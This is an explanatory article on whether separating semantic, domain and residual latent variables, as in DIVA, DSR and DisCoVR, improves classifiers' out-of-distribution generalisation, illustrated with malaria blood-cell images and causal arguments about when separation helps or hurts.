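# Does Disentangling Semantic, Domain and Noise Variables Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalisation?

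## What does the claim say, and what are the three kinds of variable?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new input. It usually does well when new inputs resemble the examples, and often much worse when they come from a different source, such as another hospital, camera or website. One response is to split the classifier's internal description of each input into three parts. The first should hold whatever determines the label, the second whatever is peculiar to the source, and the third everything else. The classifier then predicts from the first part alone. Researchers hope that predictions made without source-specific information will stay accurate when the source changes.

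### Blood cells from many patients

*DIVA* (Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses 27,558 photographs of single red blood cells from 150 infected and 50 healthy patients, taken at a hospital in Chittagong, Bangladesh. The label records whether a cell contains a malaria parasite. Giemsa stain turns the parasite pink, but it also colours the rest of the cell. That colour is fairly steady within one patient but varies greatly between patients, and some patients' cells come out pink all over, much like the parasite. A human observer easily ignores this variation, but a neural network may not.

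The parasite is the *semantic variable* because it determines the label. Stain colour is the *domain variable* because its distribution changes with the source of the data. Cell shape is the *residual variable*, which covers whatever variation remains. A *domain* is a source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, $p(x,y)$, so here each patient is a domain. The dataset contains the patient's number but no measurement of stain colour, cell shape or the parasite's appearance. These three are *latent variables*, unrecorded variables that a model assumes lie behind the images.

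Other authors call semantic variables "content", "core" or "causal", and domain variables "style", "environment" or "variation". Some use only two groups and put cell shape and stain colour together as "non-causal". A variable's role depends on the task. If the task were to identify which patient a cell came from, stain colour would be the semantic variable and the parasite would be mostly a distraction.

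### What can change between training and use

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it meets later. Several quite different things can change.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Blood-cell case |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs (covariate shift) | $p(x)$ changes; $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same | A new patient's cells are darker, but the same image still deserves the same label |
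| Change in label frequencies (label shift) | $p(y)$ changes; $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same | A heavier infection means more parasitised cells, which look as they did before |
| Changed correlation | The association between semantic and domain variables | Dark cells mostly had parasites in training and mostly lack them now |
| Unseen combination | Familiar values meet for the first time | Training had parasites only in pale cells; now they turn up in dark ones |

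The formal definitions of the first two follow *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025). In practice the kinds overlap. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which the training set contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test set contains every pairing equally often. Colour predicts shape perfectly in training but not at all in the test, which also includes unseen combinations such as red hearts. The same paper treats values that never appeared in training, such as a new colour, as a separate case. A new patient may well bring a shade of stain that no training patient had, and coping with that is a different problem from coping with familiar shades in new combinations.

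A *spurious correlation* is an association with the label that holds in training and can weaken or reverse at test time. A common example, also used in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them and fails on a cow standing on sand. Medical images can contain spurious correlations too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a benchmark whose training slides come from three hospitals and whose test slides come from a fourth. Traces of how each hospital stained its slides can help a classifier in training and hurt it at test time. In the malaria collection, a healthy patient contributes only uninfected cells, so the tint of that patient's slides always predicts "uninfected". Ilse and colleagues kept ten patients for their experiments, with 5,922 cells in all, partly because the share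 of infected cells was similar in each.

Researchers study two main settings. In *domain generalisation*, a model is trained on several domains and tested on one that was not in its training data. For example, it might be trained on images from nine patients and tested on images from a tenth. In *domain adaptation*, the model is trained on labelled source data and also on data from the target domain, usually without labels, so training could use the tenth patient's images but not the expert's labels for them. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines the two settings in much this way. They are easy to confuse when reading results, but a method that needs target images cannot help a clinic diagnose a new patient whose images were not available during training.

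The baseline in either setting is *ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the $N$ training examples from all domains and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average error,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. Nothing in this sum depends on which patient a cell came from. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) points out the consequence: training can end in many different solutions with similar training error and very different error on a new domain. A network that detects the parasite and a network that relies partly on tint may be indistinguishable until the tenth patient arrives.

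### Encoders, decoders and the variational autoencoder

The representation to be split comes from an *encoder*, a network that turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the code. A *decoder* turns a code back into an input. Many methods for separating the variables build on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which trains an encoder and a decoder together and treats the code as an estimate of the latent variables.

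*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a model in which each image $x$ is generated in two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a simple distribution $p(z)$, the *prior*, which is often a standard Gaussian. Then the image is drawn from $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, which the decoder represents. Ideally, we would choose the decoder's parameters $\theta$ to make the real images as probable as possible. That requires computing $p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which integrates over every code that might have produced the image, and this integral is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The exact distribution $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, which describes which codes probably produced a given image, is intractable too. The encoder approximates it with $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, a Gaussian over codes whose mean and spread the encoder outputs for each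 image.

For any encoder at all, the following identity holds:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(x) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So $\mathcal{L}$ can never exceed the quantity one wanted to maximise, hence its name, the *evidence lower bound*. The gap between them is exactly the encoder's error. And unlike the integral, the bound is something one can estimate by sampling:

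$$\mathcal{L}(x) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruct the input}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{stay near the prior}}.$$

The first term is higher when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that with a Gaussian decoder, this term amounts to a penalty on squared reconstruction error. The second term penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior, which stops the encoder from assigning each image an isolated point and leaving the space between points empty. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together by gradient steps. The random draw of $z$ would normally block the gradient, so the Gaussian sample is computed as the encoder's mean plus its spread times independent noise, which lets the gradient pass through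 the mean and the spread.

No term in the bound depends on the label or the patient, so a VAE can reconstruct blood cells very well with a code in which every coordinate mixes tint, shape and parasite. Separating these into three blocks takes more than the bound. DIVA, for instance, gives each block its own encoder and uses labels and patient numbers to guide what the encoders learn. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in general, unlabelled data is not enough to separate the variables without further assumptions.

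### What counts as separate

A *disentangled representation* is one in which separate parts encode separate underlying factors. Researchers agree on this general idea, but *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) states that no definition is widely accepted. It contrasts two candidates. The first requires that a change in one coordinate of the representation correspond to a change in only one factor. The second requires that a change in one factor move only one coordinate. If two coordinates both track the hue of the stain, the representation passes the first test and fails the second. If a single coordinate tracks both hue and brightness, it fails the first and passes the second.

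Both are versions of *full disentanglement*, in which each dimension encodes one factor. *Block separation* is weaker, requiring only that separate groups of coordinates encode separate groups of factors. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes "dimension-wise" methods, which represent each factor with one number, from "vector-wise" methods, which use several and so can represent more complicated factors. Block separation is enough for the malaria classifier. Hue and brightness may mix freely within the domain block as long as neither leaks into the semantic block. Most standard disentanglement scores test for one factor per dimension, so a model could score badly on them despite separating tint from parasite perfectly.

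Then there is the question of how the factors relate to one another in the world. Much of the early work assumed *statistical independence*: knowing one factor gives no information about another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat this as a special case, the one in which no factor causes any other, and often an undesirable one. Forks and knives tend to appear together in pictures, yet one might well want a representation to store them as separate things. What *causal separation* requires is that one can intervene on one factor's mechanism without altering the others. (Usage differs here too: *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) reserves "disentangled" for features with no causal effect on each other, while Schölkopf and colleagues allow such effects.)

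Suppose a clinic stains the blood of its sickest patients in a separate batch, and the batch comes out dark. Tint is then correlated with the parasite, although re-staining a cell would not infect it. A model that forces its blocks to be statistically independent therefore cannot recover both variables faithfully. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to DIVA, among others. It notes that desks are mostly found in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but a desk in a bedroom is still a desk. Its own model allows the semantic variable and the other variation to be correlated, and assumes that only their joint distribution changes from one domain to the next.

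### Where the hope came from

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave the idea its familiar form in *Representation Learning*, a review of deep learning. An image results from light sources, shapes and materials that interact in complicated ways, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They argued that an AI can understand the world only if it learns to identify and disentangle such explanatory factors, and that doing so should make representations considerably more robust. They also assumed that what one learns about one factor mostly carries over to many configurations of the others, which in effect assumes generalisation to unseen combinations. A year later, in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio wrote that anyone who could separate out the factors "would have almost solved the learning problem". These claims were conjectures, and the 2012 review left open how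 to turn the goal into a training objective.

In that review, Bengio and colleagues also distinguished disentangling from learning *invariant* features, meaning features insensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the task. Learning invariant features discards information about that variation, whereas disentangling keeps it and separates it out. Since one rarely knows in advance which variation will matter, they advised discarding as little as practical. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (2016) follows the same approach and describes a model that separates label-related factors from the rest without deleting the rest. A malaria classifier that predicts from the semantic block alone separates tint from parasite and then ignores tint, so either step might explain why it does well on a new patient.

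In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues added a causal account of why separation might help. Their example uses altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes, $P(A)$, differs between the two countries, but the physics by which altitude affects temperature is nearly the same, so $P(T\mid A)$ barely changes. A model that factors the data as $P(A)\,P(T\mid A)$ can therefore reuse $P(T\mid A)$ in the other country, but this robustness is lost if the model uses $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$ instead. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis that small changes in distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. For blood cells, a new patient would change the distribution of tints but not how a parasite appears in an image.

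The programme remains active, and its premise is contested. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) summarises that premise as saying that a causal representation delivers robustness and generalisation "for free". *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) says it is unclear how disentanglement relates to generalising to new combinations. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) raises a different worry, that what a representation should hold constant depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms, it makes sense to require that the representation contain no information about the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the features cause the label, the same requirement can remove the signal the classifier needs.

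### Three strengths of the claim

Writers on this subject slide between three claims, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

*Separation is sufficient.* A model that isolates the semantic variable and predicts from it alone will predict well in new domains. Liu and colleagues prove a conditional version, in which identifying the semantic variable bounds the error after a shift if stated assumptions hold. The bound can be loose, and the assumptions may fail. Without such conditions, a single model that separates the variables cleanly but predicts badly on a new patient would refute the claim.

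*Separation is necessary.* The 2012 review makes this claim with the word "only", and a network that works on new patients despite a thoroughly mixed representation would count against it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence that disentanglement helps as often mixed or limited, and instead examines what must be true of the representation in any model that does handle new combinations.

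*Separation beats an equally tuned model trained without it.* This claim matters most to anyone choosing a method, and it does not follow from either of the others. Separation might be sufficient yet bring no gain, if ordinary training on varied patients reaches the same accuracy, or it might be unnecessary but still the most efficient way to reach that accuracy. A fair test compares it with a model that uses the same data and a comparable network, and that has been tuned with as much effort. In their malaria experiments, Ilse and colleagues gave every competing model the same architecture at prediction time, so that architecture cannot explain a difference in scores, though tuning still could.

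## How do models separate the three variables?

Ilse and colleagues designed DIVA (Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder) for domain generalisation. It extends the variational autoencoder's bound with terms that use the patient number and the diagnosis.

### DIVA's model and objective

DIVA models each image as the output of a single decoder that takes three codes. The domain code $z_d$ comes from a Gaussian $p(z_d\mid d)$ whose mean and spread depend on the domain $d$ (the patient). The semantic code $z_y$ comes from a Gaussian $p(z_y\mid y)$ whose mean and spread depend on the label $y$ (infected or uninfected). The residual code $z_x$ comes from a standard Gaussian $p(z_x)$ and depends on neither. Small networks compute the mean and spread for each patient and each diagnosis. These networks are trained with the rest of the model, so nobody has to specify in advance what distinguishes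 one patient from another.

Three separate encoders run this process in reverse, each turning the image into a Gaussian over one of the codes. They receive only the image. A semantic encoder that also needed the diagnosis would be useless on a new patient, because the diagnosis is what the clinic wants to find out. Finally, two *auxiliary classifiers* predict the patient from $z_d$ and the diagnosis from $z_y$. For each labelled image, training maximises

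$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}(x,y,d) =\;& \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z_d,z_x,z_y)\big] \\
&-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_d\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_d\mid d)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_x\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_x)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_y\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_y\mid y)\big) \\
&+\alpha_d\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(d\mid z_d)\big]+\alpha_y\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(y\mid z_y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

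The first line is the usual reconstruction term, now with three codes. It does not depend on which code represents the tint and which represents the parasite.

The second line compares each encoder's output with the matching prior. All infected cells share one prior for $z_y$, whichever patient they came from. If two infected cells get different semantic codes because one is darker, at least one code must differ from that prior, which lowers the objective. Likewise, all of patient 7's cells share one prior for $z_d$, whether or not they contain a parasite.

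These conditional priors are not enough by themselves, because the prior networks could assign every patient the same Gaussian and the domain encoder could output that Gaussian for every image. The penalty on $z_d$ would then be zero, but $z_d$ would carry no information about the image. The third line rules this out, because a classifier cannot predict the patient from such a code. The weights $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_y$ set how much the two predictions count relative to reconstruction.

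To classify a cell from a new patient, DIVA runs only the semantic encoder and the label classifier, which together form an ordinary classifier. The decoder, the other two encoders and the patient classifier are used only during training, so they can affect the prediction only through the semantic encoder's learned weights.

### How stain colour stays out of the semantic code

The three encoders share no weights, so only three of the six terms act directly on the semantic encoder: reconstruction, its own KL penalty and the label classifier. The patient classifier trains the domain encoder and affects $z_y$ only indirectly, through the decoder. Once $z_d$ supplies the tint, a second copy in $z_y$ improves the reconstruction very little but still increases the KL penalty, so training tends to remove the copy.

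That tendency can fail. If a tint appears only in healthy patients, it helps the label classifier, and a large $\alpha_y$ can outweigh the penalty for keeping it in $z_y$.

How much domain information can remain? Averaging the semantic KL penalty over the training data gives

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_y\mid x)\,\|\,p(z_y\mid y))\big]\;\ge\; I(z_y;x\mid y)\;\ge\; I(z_y;d\mid y).
$$

Here $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The first inequality holds because the average penalty equals $I(z_y;x\mid y)$ plus another KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The second holds because the encoder receives only the image, so the patient can affect the code only through the image.

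The KL penalty thus sets an upper limit on how much $z_y$ reveals about the patient among cells with the same diagnosis. The limit is loose when the penalty is large, and the penalty usually has to be fairly large for $z_y$ to describe anything beyond the diagnosis, such as the size or position of a parasite. The limit also does not cover information that the diagnosis carries about the patient. If one patient's cells are nearly all infected, even a code that contained only the diagnosis would help identify that patient.

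Ilse and colleagues say in the notes to their published code that DIVA also works without the domain block, and is then less interpretable but simpler to optimise. Without that block, the residual block can supply the tint to the decoder. This suggests that the model may benefit from having a block to hold irrelevant variation, whether or not that block is reserved for the domain.

### DIVA on rotated digits and blood cells

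The first experiment used handwritten digits rotated by six angles, from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°, with each angle as a domain. Ilse and colleagues trained on five angles, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for every angle. DIVA averaged 97.2% accuracy, against 95.8% for the next best method. Its accuracy was about 99% when the held-out angle lay between training angles and about 93% at 0° and 75°, where most of its errors occurred. A digit turned by 45° looks much like training digits turned by 30° and 60°, but 0° and 75° lie outside the range of the training angles, so the model had to extrapolate.

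The malaria experiment was closer to the intended use. Each of the ten patients in turn served as the unseen domain. The metric was the area under the ROC curve, expressed here as the percentage of the time that a randomly chosen infected cell gets a higher infection score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. DIVA reached 95.8 and the baseline 95.2, a difference within the standard error, so the experiment did not establish that separating the variables improves classification on the task that motivated the method.

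DIVA can also learn from images without a diagnosis. The reconstruction term needs no label, but the semantic KL penalty does, so the label classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and training averages the penalty over the labels, weighted by those probabilities. In one test, adding unlabelled images from an additional domain raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%. This is DIVA's largest reported gain, but the test compared DIVA with and without the extra images, so it doesn't show how another method would do with the same images.

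The objective's weights complicate any comparison. Researchers have to choose $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_y$ because the probabilistic model does not determine them. Ilse and colleagues also increased the KL weight $\beta$ gradually during training, which stops the encoders from matching their priors before the codes contain anything useful. Sun and Buettner (2021), in *Hierarchical Variational Auto-Encoding for Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, warn that many papers in this field report only test-domain accuracy when they vary such settings. They ask for validation accuracy as well, because choosing the setting with the best test score uses information that a clinic would not have.

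Sun and Buettner also tested DIVA with domain labels that were too coarse. They coloured both the digits and their backgrounds, and put two colour schemes under each domain label. Their own model, HDUVA, received no domain labels and inferred a soft grouping from the images. On the three held-out domains, HDUVA scored 93%, 69% and 55%, while DIVA scored 88%, 56% and 50%.

To see where the colours had gone, Sun and Buettner took the domain code of one image, set the residual code to zero, and generated digits from 0 to 9 by drawing $z_y$ from the prior for each digit label. If the variables were cleanly separated, the digit should change and the colours should stay the same. For some images, DIVA produced only a coloured blur. For another, it produced recognisable digits, but a dark blue background became light blue and pink became grey. They concluded that domain information had entered $z_y$.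 Their test doesn't quite establish this, because setting the residual code to zero would also have removed any colour stored there. Coarse domain labels make it quite likely that some colour was stored there, because DIVA penalises differences among the domain codes of images that share a label, and the residual code is an obvious place for the second colour scheme.

They then grouped the malaria patients into four "virtual hospitals". They trained on three, with ten patients each, and tested on the fourth, which had 90 patients and 14,190 images.

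| Method | Accuracy on the unseen virtual hospital |
|---|---|
| HDUVA without its residual block | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| HDUVA | 0.87 ± 0.05 |
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| DIVA | 0.83 ± 0.06 |

DIVA did no better than ordinary training, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Sun and Buettner used the original papers' recommended settings for the competing methods, including DIVA, so tuning for this task might have improved DIVA's results. Removing HDUVA's residual block made almost no difference here, and lowered the score by about one percentage point on one of the coloured-digit tests. The block may still make a model easier to interpret, but these results give little reason to think it improves prediction.

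### Adding an explicit penalty for leaked information

An earlier model, DSR, has a semantic code and a domain code but no residual, and it keeps domain information out of the semantic code more directly (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Disentangled Semantic Representation for Domain Adaptation*). Cai and colleagues motivate it with a drawing of Peppa Pig, which resembles a pink hair-drier. A method that makes drawings and photographs look alike to the classifier may match the pig with photographs of hair-driers. They attribute such errors to features that mix the object with the style of the picture.

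DSR first passes an image through a standard image network. Two encoders turn the resulting features into $z_y$ and $z_d$, and a decoder rebuilds the features from both codes, which is easier than rebuilding every pixel as DIVA does. The codes have standard Gaussian priors and are assumed to be independent. Each code then feeds two classifiers, one for the information it should contain and one for the information it should not.

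On the semantic code, an ordinary label classifier brings label information in. A domain classifier works against the encoder by means of a *gradient reversal layer*. This layer leaves the code unchanged on the way forward, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The classifier thus learns to identify the domain, while the encoder learns to make the domain harder to identify. In effect, the semantic encoder minimises

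$$
\text{label error from } z_y\;-\;\lambda\times\text{domain error from } z_y .
$$

A classifier used in this way is an *adversary*. A constant code would trivially satisfy its loss term alone, since such a code contains no information about the domain, but the label classifier rules out that solution.

The domain code $z_d$ has the reverse arrangement, except that its second classifier uses a term that makes the predicted labels as uncertain as possible. DSR uses this term because it is a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled target images, so it cannot measure label error on them. Since the term never compares a prediction with a true label, an uncertain prediction is weak evidence that $z_d$ contains no information about the object.

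Cai and colleagues tested DSR on two collections of photographs and drawings of everyday objects. Office-31 has images from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera, sorted into 31 categories. Office-Home has 65 categories in four styles, from clip art to real-world photographs.

| Model | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Image network without adaptation | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Best rival | 87.7% | 62.8% |
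| DSR | 88.6% | 64.9% |
| DSR without the classifiers on the domain code | 86.4% | 61.8% |

The last row shows that removing the two classifiers on $z_d$ lowered accuracy by two to three points and put DSR below the best rival, even though the final prediction never uses $z_d$. Cai and colleagues explain that without these classifiers, information about the object moves from $z_y$ into $z_d$. Doubling the weight on the label loss recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The experiment kept the adversary on $z_y$, so it supports controlling what goes into the domain code but does not measure the benefit of removing domain information from the semantic code. *Graph Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes *DGDA*, a version for graphs that adds a residual block and likewise uses some terms to "pull" information into a block and others to "push" it out.

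Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, return to a fully probabilistic model and add an adversary to it. Their method, DisCoVR, splits the data by a recorded condition $c$, such as the patient, the site or an experimental treatment. A shared code $z$ should contain everything that does not depend on the condition, and a second code $w$ everything that does. With patients as the conditions, $w$ would hold the tint, while $z$ would hold both the parasite and the cell's shape. The objective is

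$$
\max_{q}\,\min_{g}\;\;\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z)]+\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z,w)]-\mathbb{E}[\log g(c\mid z)]-\alpha_1\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\alpha_2\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(w\mid c)\big).
$$

The first two terms are reconstructions, one from the shared code alone and the other from both codes. Reconstructing from the shared code alone prevents that code from becoming empty. In the third term, the adversary $g$ is trained to predict the condition from $z$, while the encoder is trained to increase $g$'s error. The two KL penalties serve the same purpose as in DIVA, except that the prior for $w$ is centred on the average shared code for each condition. This also encourages the model to keep $z$ informative.

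Slavutsky and colleagues make two criticisms of DIVA. First, it has no adversary, so information about the label can remain in a code that should not contain it. Second, its encoders treat the hidden variables as independent given the image, but variables that were independent beforehand can become dependent once the image is known. For example, if an observation is the sum of two independent hidden numbers and the sum is 3, learning that one number is 1 reveals that the other is 2. DisCoVR's encoders also treat the hidden variables as independent, because modelling the full dependence would take too much computation, and Slavutsky and colleagues derive a formula for how much this simplification loses.

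The researchers tested how well the models remove a condition using a dataset with two copies of each digit, one without its red channel and one without its green. The correct image from $z$ alone shows the digit in an average of the two colours. When all the condition labels were correct, DIVA's error against that average was 0.065 and DisCoVR's was 0.064. After the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, the errors rose to 0.106 and 0.087. On photographs of faces with and without glasses, DisCoVR's reconstructions from $z$ gave every face a faint pair of "pseudo-glasses". The estimated mutual information between DisCoVR's two codes was 0.030, compared with 0.188 for DIVA.

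DisCoVR separated the conditions better, though the version of DIVA in this comparison had two codes instead of the original three. The tests measured separation and reconstruction, but not how accurately a classifier predicts labels in a new domain, which is the result that matters for the malaria clinic.

| Model | Terms that bring information in | Terms that keep information out |
|---|---|---|
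| DIVA | Label classifier on $z_y$; domain classifier on $z_d$; joint reconstruction | KL penalties |
| DSR | The same two classifiers; reconstruction of features | KL penalties; domain adversary on $z_y$; uncertainty term on $z_d$ |
| DisCoVR | Reconstruction from $z$ alone; reconstruction from $z$ and $w$ | KL penalties; condition adversary on $z$ |

### What a classifier's accuracy can prove

Even if DIVA's label classifier predicts the diagnosis perfectly from $z_y$, this shows only that $z_y$ contains the diagnosis. It could contain other information too, since an exact copy of the image would pass the same test.

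The natural next step is to fit a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the finished code, and see whether it can identify the patient. For any probe $g$,

$$
I(z_y;d)\;\ge\;H(d)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(d\mid z_y)\big],
$$

where $H(d)$ is the uncertainty about the patient before anyone looks at the code. The two sides are equal only if the probe outputs the correct probability of every patient for every code. A successful probe therefore proves that at least a certain amount of information is present. A probe that does no better than chance brings the right-hand side down to zero or below, and the true amount can still be anything from zero to $H(d)$.

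Suppose two coordinates of a code have the same sign for data from one hospital and opposite signs for data from another, with all four sign patterns equally common. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the hospital. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each coordinate, so it always gives both hospitals a probability of one half, whereas a small neural network can identify the hospital without error.

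An adversary has the same limitation, and training makes it worse because the encoder adapts to what that particular adversary can detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary whose accuracy stayed near chance (50%) throughout training. A new classifier fitted to the finished representation could still recover some of the demographic attribute, though less than without adversarial training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that predict age. The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the attribute, but logistic regression afterwards still recovered a considerable signal. The paper gives two likely causes: the adversary had too little capacity, and the attribute was correlated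 with the target.

A larger adversary sometimes helps. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) varied the adversary from 100 to 10,000 units and found that the choice of size could reduce how much information a later classifier recovered, but the best size depended on the task. Adversarial training can also fail for reasons other than the adversary's size. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a simple linear case in which the unwanted attribute and the label agree on the examples closest to the decision boundary. A representation that still uses the attribute can then give the adversary the same accuracy as one that does not, so training on the adversary's score does not favour the clean representation.

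Even a mathematical guarantee of removal applies only to the class of classifiers it names. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when no classifier of a simple linear kind can recover a binary attribute from a representation, someone can still construct a softmax classifier with more than two output classes that recovers it. If a probe fails to recover the patient from DIVA's $z_y$, the result is therefore worth reporting with the probe's type and size, because a stronger probe may succeed. The KL penalty, by contrast, limits what any classifier could find, but only among cells with the same diagnosis, and the limit loosens as the penalty's value grows.

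## Why would separation help under shift, and when would it hurt?

Suppose the separation has worked, so that one code represents the parasite, another represents the stain colour, and no probe of any size can recover the colour from the parasite code. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, give the usual reason to expect better predictions from the parasite code alone. They treat a change of domain as an intervention on the non-causal features, so a classifier that uses only the causal features should be unaffected.

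### The argument and its premises

Write $s$ for the semantic variable and $v$ for the domain variable. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Given $s$, the domain variable adds no information about the label: $p(y\mid s,v)=p(y\mid s)$.
2. The dependence $p(y\mid s)$ is the same in every domain.
3. The encoder recovers $s$ from the images of a new domain.
4. Therefore a predictor that uses $s$ alone keeps its accuracy in the new domain.

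The claim that the label depends on $s$ alone can be causal or statistical. The causal claim holds for the blood cells, because stain colour does not cause infection. The statistical claim can still be false. A blurred spot might be a parasite or a speck of dirt, and if a clinic's sickest patients all had dark slides, a dark background would make "parasite" the better guess.

If the statistical claim were true, the best predictor from $s$ and $v$ together would ignore $v$, and ordinary training on enough varied data would find that predictor, so separation would add little. Discarding $v$ could still help when data are scarce, or when $s$ and $v$ are so strongly associated in training that a predictor can use either with the same error. Otherwise, discarding $v$ helps only where $v$ carries extra information in training and that information becomes misleading after the shift.

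Extra information of this kind is common when some causes of the outcome go unrecorded. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse a small model with an observed cause $C_2$, a hidden cause $C_1$, and a feature $X$ that reflects both. The outcome $Y$ is the sum of the two causes plus noise, while $X$ is the hidden cause minus the observed one, plus noise of its own. Both causes and both noise terms are independent standard Gaussians. Since $X$ does not cause $Y$, the argument above recommends discarding it. But $X$ is a *proxy* for the hidden cause, and the best predictor from both features, $(3C_2+X)/2$, has a mean squared error of 1.5, against 2 for $C_2$ alone. If a researcher fits both predictors to unshifted data and then applies them after a shift, the errors are:

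| Shift | Error using $C_2$ only | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None, or extra noise in $C_2$ | $2$ | $1.5$ |
| Mean of the hidden cause moves by $\delta$ | $2+\delta^2$ | $1.5+\delta^2/4$ |
| Extra noise of variance $\delta^2$ in $X$ | $2$ | $1.5+\delta^2/4$ |

Discarding $X$ helps only when $X$ itself becomes noisy and $\delta^2$ exceeds 2. When the hidden cause shifts, discarding $X$ makes the damage worse. Zuo and Wang fit their predictors to a mixture of shifted environments and get different numbers but the same pattern.

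The hidden cause also undermines the premise that $p(y\mid s)$ is the same everywhere. If $u$ is the hidden cause, then in domain $d$

$$p_d(y\mid s)=\int p(y\mid s,u)\,p_d(u\mid s)\,du,$$

which changes whenever $p_d(u\mid s)$ does, even though the mechanism $p(y\mid s,u)$ stays fixed. A method that accepts only stable relationships may then find none. In a bike-sharing application, Zuo and Wang report that an invariance-based method ended up using no features at all and predicting a constant.

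Even when no variables are hidden, $p(y\mid s)$ changes if the label produces the features and label frequencies change. For example, a parasite test might be right for 75% of both infected and uninfected cells. If half the cells are infected, a positive result means a 75% chance of infection. If only a tenth are infected, that chance falls to 25%, because false positives from the many healthy cells outnumber the true positives. A predictor that follows the test is still right 75% of the time, but always answering "uninfected" would now be right 90% of the time.

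The labelling rule may also differ between domains, for instance if two laboratories use different criteria for "infected". *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies this case, in which $p(y\mid x)$ varies across domains, and proves that ordinary pooled training is suboptimal and that a classifier with access to domain information can do strictly better.

Recovery of $s$ from new images is guaranteed only under assumptions about how the training domains vary. The new domain may have a different style, such as sketches of horses when the training images were photographs of horses. Sheth and colleagues call this *diversity shift*. An encoder that copes with a changed correlation can still fail here, because it has never processed anything like a sketch. DIVA's errors on digits rotated by 0° and 75°, outside its training range, are a mild case. A similar problem arises when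 the semantic variable takes new values. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that its predictor is optimal for values of the causal variable within the training range, but the proof does not cover values outside it.

Even when all three premises hold, accuracy can fall on a new patient. The patient might have mostly early-stage parasites, which are hard to tell from dirt. More of the cells would then be ambiguous, even though the relation between appearance and diagnosis would be unchanged.

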